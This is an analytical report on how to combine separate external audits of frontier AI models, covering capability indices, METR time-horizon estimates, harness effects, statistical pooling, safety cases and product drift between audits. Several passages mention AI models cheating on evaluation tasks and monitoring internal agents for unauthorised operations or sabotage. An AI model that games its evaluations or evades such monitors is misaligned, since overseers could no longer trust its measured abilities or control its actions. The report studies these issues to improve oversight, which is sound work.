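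Unlike the version above, Epoch's formula multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty by a slope, which is different for each benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score for a model at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score for a model at 145 | 49% | 48% |
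| Expected score for a model at 150 | 59% | 72% |

In this range, a gain of 10 percentage points corresponds to about five index points on WeirdML but only about two on ARC-AGI. An auditor who averaged the raw percentages would treat the two gains as equal.

Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on its index, so ten points is half the distance between those two models. It includes a model only if at least four of the model's benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90% after Epoch adjusts them to a common range. A benchmark on which a model scores close to 0% or 100% does little to distinguish it from other models.

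Even with 41 benchmarks, the index often can't rank models with similar scores. These are some of the scores in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with 90% intervals.

| Model | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 149.0 to 157.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 150.3 | 148.8 to 152.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 146.6 to 152.6 |
| o3-pro | 148.8 | 146.9 to 153.7 |

The four intervals all overlap, although the models came out over six months. An audit series that linked far fewer tests would have even wider intervals.

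A more basic objection is that capability may not be one quantity. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models, so no single difficulty score fits both. The post tries using four separate skills instead of one general ability. Epoch has also found a second pattern in benchmark scores, which it calls "Claudiness". This suggests that one number leaves something out even when comparing only AI models.

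Distances on the index also depend on the statistical model behind it. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the ECI to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 isn't really the same improvement as a rise from 85 to 100. This is a minor problem if only the order of models matters, but a serious one when someone calculates that progress has doubled in speed, because stretching the upper part of the scale would change the answer.

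Some evidence suggests that different skills improve together. In 2025, METR compared nine benchmarks in areas including mathematics, computer use and self-driving, and found broadly similar rates of improvement in time horizons. A single index may therefore be adequate for following the industry's general direction. It is much less suitable for auditing whether a model can help with a particular kind of attack, since two models with the same index could differ greatly in that ability.

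Anthropic has adapted Epoch's method. *Epoch AI*, a third-party page about the organisation, says that Anthropic's version (the AECI) includes around 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal and public parts, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* offers a best guess that the AECI contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch's index.

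An audit series could copy Epoch's approach by having several auditors test some of the same models. But Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that Epoch mostly has to use whatever scores are available, and that its researchers want better infrastructure for like-for-like comparisons. Auditors could avoid much of this problem by planning their tests together.

### Cheating, new tasks and a different harness

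These four results show how much a figure can move when the evaluator changes the method or the comparison.

| Result | What changed | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon | Treatment of cheating | 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon | METR's old and new task suites | 4 hours 49 minutes; 5 hours 20 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Harness | 62.7%; 99.9% |
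| Speed-up of progress since October 2025 | Anthropic's models only, or all developers' | 1.9 times; 1.4 times |

The scoring rule for runs with cheating changes GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated time horizon by a factor of at least 24. Counting such a run as a failure gives a lower estimate than counting it as a success, and leaving it out usually gives one in between. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the current doubling time of time horizons at about 129 days, so the choice of scoring rule makes as much difference as more than a year and a half of progress.

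None of these rules is right for every purpose. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure can make the model look less capable than it is. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Leaving it out can also distort the result, because models may cheat more on tasks they find hard, and the remaining tasks would then be easier than the full set. For an audit of dangerous capabilities, the higher figures deserve attention even if the lowest best describes the model's honest work.

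The two higher estimates are also much less certain than they look. METR could hardly put an upper limit on its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and estimates of 71 or 270 hours depend even more on extending the fitted curve beyond the tasks people have been timed on. To compare results, two auditors would have to use the same rule and be equally good at detecting cheating. If one auditor's monitor missed half the cases, the model it tested would seem more capable for that reason alone.

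The change for Claude Opus 4.5 was small by comparison. Its time horizon rose by 11%, or about half an hour, on Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of METR's suite released in January 2026 with more tasks and new infrastructure for running them. That rise is well within the uncertainty of the old estimate, which had a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, according to Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR thought the upper end was probably noise from limited data.

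The new suite made a bigger difference to the apparent speed of progress. METR's time horizon estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from about nine minutes to about four. Opus 4.5's time horizon was roughly 32 times as long as that model's on the old suite and roughly 80 times as long on the new one. *METR time horizons now 10x year* notes that METR's estimated rate of progress became much higher with the update, and puts recent growth at about ten times a year. Comparing GPT-4's figure from the old suite with Opus 4.5's from the new one gives a ratio of about 36, which is wrong on either suite.

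METR has also changed an estimate without any new tests. According to Metavert, METR first reported Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 14.5 hours, then revised it to about 12 hours after a correction to the analysis in March 2026. Auditors can recalculate all the older estimates after such a correction only if they have kept the results of individual runs; otherwise, the series will mix old and new methods.

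The results for Opus 4.5 also conflict with the one-parameter model in the linking example. At a 50% success rate, Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon METR had recorded. At an 80% success rate, its time horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. The one-parameter model assumes that the more capable of two AI systems has a better chance on every task, so that system must have the longer time horizon at both success rates. An auditor interested in reliability could therefore rank models differently from one interested in what they can sometimes do, without either making a mistake.

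The ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026. Both are from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles that the foundation runs. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context, the text it can draw on while it works.

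If the two scores were simple success rates, changing the harness would make a difference of 6.4 units in the one-parameter model, many times the 0.7 in the linking example. The 6.4 figure is unstable, because it would fall to 4.1 if the 99.9% score were 99%. But even 4.1 is far larger than any plausible linking error, so auditors could track task difficulty carefully across a series and still get the comparison wrong by changing the harness.

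A common harness is fairer for comparing companies, but an auditor who wants to know the most a model can do should use whichever harness works best. That isn't always the developer's own, as METR found with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Auditors in a series could run some of their tests both ways, so that readers could make either comparison.

### Why Anthropic's speed-up depends on the comparison

Based on the AECI, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up to 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With all developers included, METR's estimate was reportedly 1.4.

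Both figures could be correct, because a company can accelerate more than the industry if it was previously slower. Suppose that Anthropic's models used to gain 13 points a year and now gain 25, while the best models from all companies used to gain 18. If Anthropic now sets the pace, the industry is also gaining 25 points a year. The present rate is then 1.9 times Anthropic's old rate but only 1.4 times the industry's. (These rates are invented to show the arithmetic.)

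METR's caveats make this explanation plausible. According to Infobae, METR warned that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually low and that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check. Either could make 1.9 an overestimate of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. According to a German version of the report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR also saw reasons the figure might be too low, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen further. Overall, METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

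nostalgebraist, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, gives a more specific explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress on the public ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and progress in the industry's best models did not become four times as fast. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning models as OpenAI did, but later.

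This is a serious challenge to METR's view that most of the current acceleration probably comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its research. Anthropic's change also appears on the public index, so its private benchmarks and unreleased models can't fully explain it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives nostalgebraist's account some support, because a separate, faster trend for reasoning models was the best fit for three of its four measures. But METR saw much more of Anthropic's internal evidence than any outsider, and the public report leaves out most of what METR found most informative.

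The two explanations should lead to different results over the next year or two. If Anthropic has had a one-time gain from reasoning models, its progress should continue at roughly the new rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI assistance is the main cause and keeps improving, progress should speed up further. New benchmarks or a large increase in computing power could distort this comparison, so it would need to use the same index and the same companies throughout.

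The estimate also depends on the shape of the trend line. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used an AI model to redraw METR's chart with other assumptions. One version allowed for a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a more capable family of models, followed by faster growth. The new growth rate was 1.63 times the old one. When the trend instead changed ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, the ratio was 1.69. Both figures are inside METR's confidence interval, but they suggest some of the apparent acceleration could be a one-time improvement.

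Epoch's researchers have pointed out a similar weakness in their own method, which looks for a single date when progress changed speed. A gradual acceleration would need a different method. For a series of audits, it would be safer to publish the scores with their dates and intervals so that others can fit their own trends. A ratio such as 1.9 should always come with the period and the group of models used as its baseline. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and a reader who didn't know that METR had added newer models might think progress had sped up between the two reports.

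### Secret anchors and a shared checkpoint

The most direct way to check whether two auditors' results are comparable is to have both test the same checkpoint. Suppose that, after linking, one auditor puts the model's ability at 1.0 and the other at 1.4. The model is identical, so the difference of 0.4 must come from chance or from the auditors' methods. If the difference persisted over enough runs, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and the auditors could look for the cause or subtract 0.4 from the second auditor's later results.

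That correction works only if the difference between the auditors is the same for other models. To check this, the auditors would need to test a second checkpoint, preferably from another company. If the second auditor's result were 0.4 higher than the first's on one model and 0.1 lower on the other, no single correction would be right, and the auditors should report a range.

Auditors would also need anchor tasks that developers can't train on. A body independent of the companies could write the tasks and give them only to approved auditors. But running a task through the API sends it to the developer's servers, so auditors would need a guarantee that the company doesn't keep the text. They could also retire some anchors after every round. With 30 anchors, they could replace ten each time and use the other 20 to connect one round with the next.

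Small errors add up when audits are linked in a chain. If each link has a standard error of 0.2, and the errors are independent, a comparison across four links has a standard error of 0.4. Keeping old checkpoints available would help with both this error and leaked tasks, because auditors could give new tasks to the old and new models and compare them without old anchor tasks. A company would have to keep the old model's weights and safeguards and let auditors use them years later.

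Auditors can also test the link itself. They would estimate each model's ability from half of the anchors and use that estimate to predict the model's success rate on the other half. If the predictions were consistently too high for one company's models and too low for another's, one scale would not be enough for that set of tasks. This test needs no extra access and could be part of every audit that uses anchors.

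Two auditors can most easily test the same checkpoint when the model's weights are public, which is one reason the institutes' exercise with Llama worked. With a closed model, the company has to confirm that both auditors have the same version. METR, for example, received two checkpoints of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If a second auditor had tested only the first, the two auditors could have reported different results under the same model name, and both could have been correct.

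## How can partial results support one conclusion?

Even after auditors put their results on one scale, the same audits can support quite different conclusions, depending on the question. An insurer covering many companies may want the average failure rate across the industry. A regulator worried about catastrophe needs to know how bad the worst system could be, because one reckless developer could cause a catastrophe even if the others are careful. A company's board wants a judgement about that company, and much of the evidence may come from interviews and incident logs.

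### Three audits with no failures

Suppose three audits each test a system in 100 runs and find no dangerous failures. A system that fails in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 100 independent runs without a failure (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Each audit therefore supports a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3% on the failure rate of the system it tested.

If all three audits tested the same checkpoint in the same setting, the evaluator can pool their results. With 300 clean runs, the upper bound falls to about 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

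If the audits tested three different systems, 1% is still a valid bound on their average failure rate, but not on the highest of the three rates. One system might fail 2.9% of the time while the other two never fail. The average would then be just under 1%, and all three audits would find no failures about 5% of the time.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Failure rate of one system, if all 300 runs tested it | 1% |
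| Average failure rate of three different systems | 1% |
| Failure rate of the worst of the three | 3% |
| A separate bound for each system, with all three correct at once | 4% |

The bound on the worst system stays at 3% because it can be wrong only if that system was lucky in its own 100 runs. If separate bounds for three systems each have a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low can reach 14%. To be 95% confident in all three together, the evaluator needs about 98.3% confidence in each, which raises each bound to 4%. These figures don't apply to unaudited systems.

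They also assume that the runs are independent, and an auditor who repeats a few tasks many times learns less than the number of runs suggests. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the noise between attempts at one task from the differences between tasks. If an auditor tries M tasks N times each, the variance of the average success rate is:

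(variance between tasks + variance of a single attempt ÷ N) ÷ M

More attempts at each task reduce the error from chance variation between attempts, but not the error from testing only a sample of tasks. In one example, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, for an average of 35%. If an auditor drew ten such tasks and tried each ten times, the standard error would be 9.1 percentage points. An auditor who treated the 100 attempts as 100 different tasks would report 4.8 points. Trying the same ten tasks 100 times each would lower the standard error only to 8.3 points.

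The mistake can be worse when failures are rare. If a model either always or never fails a given task, ten tasks without a failure support an upper bound of only 26% on its failure rate across tasks, however often the auditor repeats those ten.

### Three problems in 12 of 48 cells

Missing audits usually cause more uncertainty than too few runs do. Suppose auditors examined 12 of the grid's 48 combinations of developer, setting and quarter, and found a serious problem in three. The share of the whole grid with a serious problem could be anywhere from 3/48 (6%), if none of the other 36 combinations has one, to 39/48 (81%), if all of them do.

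The gap between these figures is 75 percentage points, which is the share of cells that nobody audited. More runs in the 12 audited cells wouldn't narrow it. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls this an identification problem, one that would remain even with an unlimited sample of the same kind. The range also depends on every verdict being right. If up to three of the nine clean verdicts could be wrong, the top of the range rises to 88%.

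According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), William Cochran tried worst-case bounds like these for surveys with missing answers in 1953 but gave them up because they were often too conservative. Charles Manski later revived the approach in economics. Whether a range as wide as 6% to 81% is useful depends on the regulator's threshold. A regulator that would act if more than 5% of cells had a serious problem could act on it, but one with a threshold of 50% would need to know more.

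Manski also argues that people are more likely to agree on a conclusion when it rests on weaker assumptions. This matters for AI audits because companies and their critics will probably disagree about what the unaudited cells contain. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends stating each added assumption and reporting how much it narrows the range.

Knowing why a cell is empty can justify some of these assumptions. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) applies this idea to a study of HIV in Malawi. Some people's HIV status was missing because they had moved or because staff had been careless, neither of which was related to infection. Treating those cases as missing at random narrowed the bounds without assuming anything about people missing for other reasons.

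An evaluator can do the same with the grid. The table allows for chance in which cells the evaluator drew, at 95% confidence.

| Assumption about the 36 empty cells | Share of all cells with a problem |
|---|---|
| None | 6% to 81% |
| The evaluator left out 24 by lot, and developers refused access to 12 | 6% to 63% |
| The evaluator left out all 36 by lot | 8% to 52% |

Even a random choice leaves a wide range, because there are only 12 audits. A series can use these narrower ranges only if someone has recorded, for each blank, whether the evaluator skipped it or the developer refused. That record would take almost no effort to keep.

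### How a hierarchical model borrows strength

The bounds so far do not use the result for an audited cell as evidence about neighbouring cells, which is often too cautious. If a developer had serious problems in its app and its API, most people would worry about its internal use too.

Statisticians can quantify this intuition with a hierarchical model, in which each developer has its own rate of problems but all the rates are assumed to come from a common distribution, estimated from the data. Each developer's estimate then moves from its own results towards the overall average. It moves further for developers with few audits, and less when developers differ a lot. This is called partial pooling, or borrowing strength.

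Suppose that four developers each had three audits, and that all three audits of developer A found a problem while none of the others did. Suppose also that the common distribution carries the same weight as four earlier audits of each developer, one of which found a problem (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 3). The estimate for A is (1 + 3) / (4 + 3), or 57%, and the estimate for each of the others is (1 + 0) / (4 + 3), or 14%.

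| Estimated chance of a problem in an unaudited cell | Developer A | Developers B, C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Using only that developer's audits | 100% | 0% |
| Treating all 12 audits alike | 25% | 25% |
| Hierarchical model | 57% | 14% |

The 100% and 0% estimates are far too extreme to be justified by three audits each, and the 25% estimate doesn't account for an obvious pattern. The hierarchical model avoids both faults. It also predicts that 6 to 19 of the 48 cells (13% to 40%) have a problem, a much narrower range than the one without assumptions.

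The narrower range depends on how similar the developers are, and four developers provide little evidence about that. If the common distribution were given the weight of 12 earlier audits, with the same average, the estimates would be 40% for A and 20% for the others. An evaluator should therefore show the results under several reasonable settings.

*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) shows the benefit of a hierarchical statistical model in a simulation with two AI models and three question-answering tasks, one of which had few questions. A standard resampling method gave an interval of −5.9 to +1.0 percentage points for the difference in accuracy, which includes zero even though the two AI models did differ. The hierarchical model used prior information about the tasks to reduce the effect of noisy results from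 the small task. In a real audit, nobody would know whether the prior information was right.

The groups can also be different configurations of one fixed system, such as prompt templates, instead of developers. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses this grouping to estimate from a few trials how much performance depends on the configuration. Auditors could use the same approach to estimate how much a score might change under another harness.

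But a hierarchical model can't link audits that have nothing in common. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a joint model to nine benchmarks, with effects for benchmarks, tasks, AI models and scaffolds (the software around a model, which is part of the harness). Each benchmark had too few scaffolds to estimate their effects well alone, but some AI models and scaffolds appeared on several benchmarks, which connected the results. According to the paper, the method can still produce an estimate where no such connection exists, but the data provide no evidence for it. If one auditor tested only Anthropic's models with its own harness and another tested only Google's with a different one, a hierarchical model would still estimate a difference between the companies, but that estimate would come from the evaluators' assumptions.

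*Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) describes a more cautious way to borrow information across tasks when each has a few human labels and many automatic scores. The method uses data from all the tasks to make each estimate more precise, and the estimates remain valid even if the tasks differ. This would suit a series of audits in which people check only some of the transcripts. It wouldn't help with a cell that nobody has examined, because it still requires human labels.

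### When developers choose what auditors see

Borrowing strength assumes that the audited cells are similar to the others, apart from differences the statistical model includes. This assumption can fail badly if developers influence which cells are audited. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

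Suppose 24 of the 48 cells have a serious problem, and developers give auditors access to three of those 24 and nine of the 24 clean cells. The auditors find problems in three of 12 cells, or 25%, when the true share is 50%. If only 12 of the 48 cells had problems and the auditors had chosen 12 cells at random, the most likely result would also be three of 12. A hierarchical model fitted to these results can't distinguish the two situations.

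More audits with the same pattern of access would make the error worse. If developers doubled access, auditors would find problems in 6 of 24 cells. The estimate would still be 25%, but a method that treated the 24 cells as a random sample would give a narrower range and almost rule out the true answer. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) shows more generally that when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, nobody can calculate the average from the observed data without further assumptions. The worst-case bounds are then the best available.

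An evaluator can at least show how strong the selection would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose three of 12 audited cells had problems. If clean cells were twice as likely as problem cells to be audited, the true share with problems would be about 40%. If they were three times as likely, it would be about 50%. Readers could then judge which figure was plausible, perhaps from how often developers had refused access. The same calculation works when a company allows an audit but doesn't publish a bad result.

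### Safety arguments and expert judgement

An auditor judging one company may have a test score, a staff interview and a description of the company's approval process, which have no common unit. One way to combine them is a structured safety argument, which engineers call a safety case. It starts with a main claim, breaks that into smaller claims, and cites evidence for each.

For example, the main claim might be that AI agents inside a company couldn't run a large unauthorised operation without staff noticing. This is true only if the company's monitors cover every internal agent, the monitors recognise such an operation, and staff follow up on alerts. One audit may have stress-tested the monitors in spring, and another may have interviewed staff in autumn. If neither checked whether the monitors covered every agent, the argument makes that gap obvious, whereas a combined score for the two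 audits could hide it.

Auditors can be less confident in a conclusion than in each of the claims it depends on. If they are 90% confident in each of the three claims, their confidence that all three are true should be 73% if the claims are independent, and could be anywhere from 70% to 90% otherwise. Adding a backup safeguard, by contrast, can lower the risk of failure. Two safeguards that each have a 10% chance of failing will both fail only 1% of the time if their failures are independent, but up to 10% of the time if the same fault can disable both. Separate audits of the two safeguards wouldn't reveal that risk unless someone also looked for shared causes of failure.

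METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest real examples of outsiders checking such arguments. Each review summarizes Anthropic's case before assessing it, which helps because evidence and reasoning can fail separately. In March, METR thought the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 mostly presented its evidence clearly. METR later objected that Anthropic's argument about automated research left out a possibility. More confidence in the claims Anthropic did make would not have fixed that omission. In late 2025, METR said it aimed to begin work on safety cases about alignment in 2026.

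Where evidence doesn't settle a claim, evaluators can ask experts for probabilities. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the risk from a set of attack scenarios without AI, then uses indicators such as benchmark performance to estimate how AI changes the steps of each attack. Some of the figures come from a Delphi process, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. The study also ran a version with language models in place of experts. It connects all the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which factors influence which, and samples from it many times to get a range for the final risk.

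Such a network could combine findings from several audits, for example one of a model's hacking skills and another of the filters on its API. The final range would still be too narrow if the experts were all wrong in the same direction.

METR's assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic combined its evidence less formally. It used the benchmark estimate of 1.9 times and gave little weight to staff polls. According to The Indian Express, employees who used the most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Averaging the two figures would be meaningless, because the first describes the company's progress and the second describes employees' impressions of their own productivity.

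*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, gives METR's overall range as roughly 1.3 to 3. This is wider than the range of 1.5 to 2.8 from benchmarks alone, even though METR had added evidence. The wider range is reasonable because the benchmark interval covers only statistical error, while METR's overall judgement also allows for doubts about whether the benchmarks measure the right thing. Pooling runs of the same test can reduce only the statistical error.

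Expert judgement can also confirm what the experts already believed. But thezvi writes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That makes it less likely that METR read its expectations into the evidence. When evaluators disagree, as METR's did, a series of audits would be more useful if each evaluator published a separate range.

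### How a lead auditor relies on other auditors

Financial auditors have long had to form one opinion from the work of several teams. When a parent company owns subsidiaries in many countries, different firms may audit them, and a lead auditor gives an opinion on the accounts of the whole group. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets the rules for these audits in *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022).

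The lead auditor must decide at the start whether it can expect enough evidence to form an opinion. It then directs the other auditors, tells them which errors to report, and reviews their work. If their work isn't good enough, the lead auditor must arrange further work. The table lists some of these duties and what they might mean for AI audits.

| Duty of the lead auditor in a group audit | Possible equivalent for AI audits |
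|---|---|
| Take sole responsibility for the opinion, normally without naming the other auditors | One organisation answers for the combined conclusion |
| Confirm that the other auditors are independent, competent and have enough time | Check an evaluator's ties to the company, and whether two weeks was long enough |
| Set a lower error threshold for each part than for the whole | Require a stricter bound from each audit than the combined conclusion needs |
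| Check adjustments for different accounting policies and year-ends | Adjust for different scoring rules and audit windows |
| Decline, withdraw or give no opinion if management's restrictions leave too little evidence | Give no verdict on a company that withheld too much |

The lower threshold deals with what the standard calls aggregation risk. Suppose a lead auditor can tolerate errors of up to $10 million in the group's accounts. If four subsidiaries each have an undetected error of $4 million, no single error exceeds that limit, but together they total $16 million. The 4% joint bound for three AI systems follows similar reasoning, since results that are each acceptable may not be acceptable together.

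The duty to withhold an opinion would change current practice most. If only four of six companies gave access, a lead auditor under these rules couldn't assume that the other two were similar, whereas an evaluator today might generalize to "the industry".

However, a corporate group has a parent company that controls its subsidiaries. IAASB's standard requires the group's management to acknowledge that it must provide all relevant information and unrestricted access to staff. Nobody could promise this on behalf of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together. Financial auditors can also express errors in money and add them up, while a weak filter and a badly supervised agent have no common unit. The lead auditor of a group can read the other auditors' files, which confidentiality agreements would often prevent in AI.

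The rules fit audits of a single AI company better. When METR and SecureBio reviewed different parts of Anthropic's August risk report, neither was responsible for an opinion on the whole report. A lead auditor would have had to decide whether METR's lightweight review of the misalignment section was enough to rely on, and who should examine the sections nobody had covered. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or consortia when one auditor lacks the necessary expertise. A consortium could adopt much of the group-audit standard without waiting for a law.

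### Few attempts to combine real AI audits

Very little published work uses these methods to combine several external audits of frontier AI. Most of the statistical work combines tasks within one study or benchmarks on one leaderboard. For instance, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) used a hierarchical model to combine five tasks in a trial that compared novices using AI with novices using only the internet. The same team ran all five tasks under one protocol, so the trial avoided most of the problems that an audit series has.

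METR's four-company exercise in spring 2026 is the closest attempt at an industry-wide conclusion. But METR did the work itself and used judgement to combine the evidence, so the exercise didn't test a method for combining reports from separate auditors.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports reviewers' grades for nine companies on subjects including current harms, safety frameworks and governance. On existential safety, the weakest subject, no company scored above C− and most got D or lower. The best grade for sharing information was B+. An overall grade would let good information sharing make up for poor preparation against catastrophe, so a reader interested in the worst case should use the separate grades.

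*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares AI systems in a table of this kind. Of its 70 basic entries, 13 are estimates because direct figures weren't available. With a sample of ten, the interval for the correlation between capability and attack success rate ranged from negative to positive. The paper presents its results as hypotheses to investigate and warns against treating companies' safety reports or academic attack papers as an unbiased census.

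### Predicting audits that evaluators have set aside

Evaluators could test a method of combining audits by hiding some completed audits and checking how well the method predicts their results. *In-season prediction of batting averages* (2008) did this kind of test on methods that use data on all the players to estimate each one's average, using earlier results to predict later ones. The biology trial used a related technique, leave-one-out cross-validation, to choose between models that treated the five tasks separately and models that pooled them.

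If 12 audits each measured a failure rate, the evaluators could test their prediction method by hiding each result in turn and predicting it from the other 11. If the method gives 90% ranges, about 11 of the 12 results should fall inside them. Four or more misses would be good evidence against the method, since that would happen less than 3% of the time if the ranges were well calibrated. But a method whose "90%" ranges were right only 70% of the time would still have three or fewer misses about half the time, so 12 audits can reliably expose only severe overconfidence.

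The evaluators should also hide all of one developer's audits at once. Otherwise, a method could do well by copying results from the same developer's other cells, and nobody would learn whether it works for a developer that has never been audited. For conclusions that depend on judgement, two teams could work separately from the same records. If they disagreed widely, readers would know that the conclusion depended heavily on who wrote it.

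None of this would detect selection by developers, since every hidden audit is one that a developer allowed. To detect it, evaluators need results from cells that developers didn't choose. They could record their predictions, draw four of the 36 empty cells at random and audit them. If a quarter of the empty cells had a serious problem, the chance of finding such problems in at least three of the four would be only about 4%. Developers would have to agree to admit the auditors before the draw.

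## How long does a finding hold before the next audit?

The methods for combining audits treat each result as a description of the system, but developers keep changing their systems after the auditors leave. A finding from March may no longer apply to the product people use in June, even if its name is the same. How long the finding holds depends on how often the system changes and how much each change matters.

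### How a product changes under the same name

When an AI product starts to behave differently, the cause may be something around the model rather than the new model users often suspect. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists many possible causes, including changes to the checkpoint, system prompt and serving.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
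| Checkpoint | In January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one |
| System prompt (standing instructions to the model) | In 2025, Grok ran on X with altered instructions on three occasions, because of rogue employees or bad updates |
| Tools and product settings | In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its coding product |
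| Safeguards | Anthropic's classifiers had an eleven-month gap |
| Serving (the software and hardware that run the model) | Infrastructure bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak in 2025 |
| Elicitation | A new jailbreak or a larger token budget gets more out of the same model |

Better elicitation can make a finding out of date even if the developer changes nothing. Gomez and colleagues expect assurance about models to weaken quickly, partly because jailbreaks and prompting methods keep improving. They think logging and access controls change more slowly.

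People can also start using the same system differently, as Vadlamani and colleagues point out. Suppose a model fails in 1% of ordinary conversations and 10% of tasks where it uses tools. If tool use grows from a tenth of all use to half, the overall failure rate rises from 1.9% to 5.5%.

Three changes made Claude Code worse within seven weeks in spring 2026. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long thinking made the interface seem frozen. Users complained that the product felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. An update on 26 March introduced a caching bug, which Anthropic fixed on 10 April. On 16 April, Anthropic instructed the model to be less wordy, which, combined with other prompt changes, made its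 code worse. Anthropic removed the instruction four days later.

These changes reached different users at different times, so the complaints didn't point to one cause. Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback, and its internal tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the changes did not affect the API or the model's weights, so an auditor testing through the API would have missed them. Quarterly audits of Claude Code itself on 1 March and 1 June would also have missed them, because all three changes began and ended between those dates. The changes made the product worse at coding rather than more dangerous, but a similar edit could weaken a safeguard.

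Serving problems can be even harder to notice because they may affect only some requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's responses between August and early September 2025. If such a bug affected 16% of requests and lowered their success rate from 50% to 30%, the overall rate would fall by only 3.2 percentage points. An auditor would need about 3,800 runs before the bug appeared and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop.

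### Changes in the system and changes in the test

A score can also change because the test changed, or because the test measures something other than what its name suggests. The best-known example is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. It first asked both versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that accuracy had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%.

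All 500 numbers in the original test were prime. The critique *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". GPT-4 had mostly switched its default answer, and the critique concluded that both versions were equally bad at the task.

Chen and colleagues then revised the study, using 500 primes and 500 composites. Accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the June version answered "composite" about 99% of the time. The choice of composite numbers probably explains much of the remaining disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000. More than half of the composites in that range are even, and the March version could recognise even numbers. The critics used only products of two primes and excluded any with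 a factor below 30, so the model couldn't rely on spotting even numbers or other small factors.

The size of the drop also depended on the prompt. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 33 points between March and June when Chen and colleagues asked it to reason step by step, but by 8.6 points, from 59.6% to 51.0%, when they left out that instruction. The June version had largely stopped following the instruction, and the average reply shrank from 638 characters to four.

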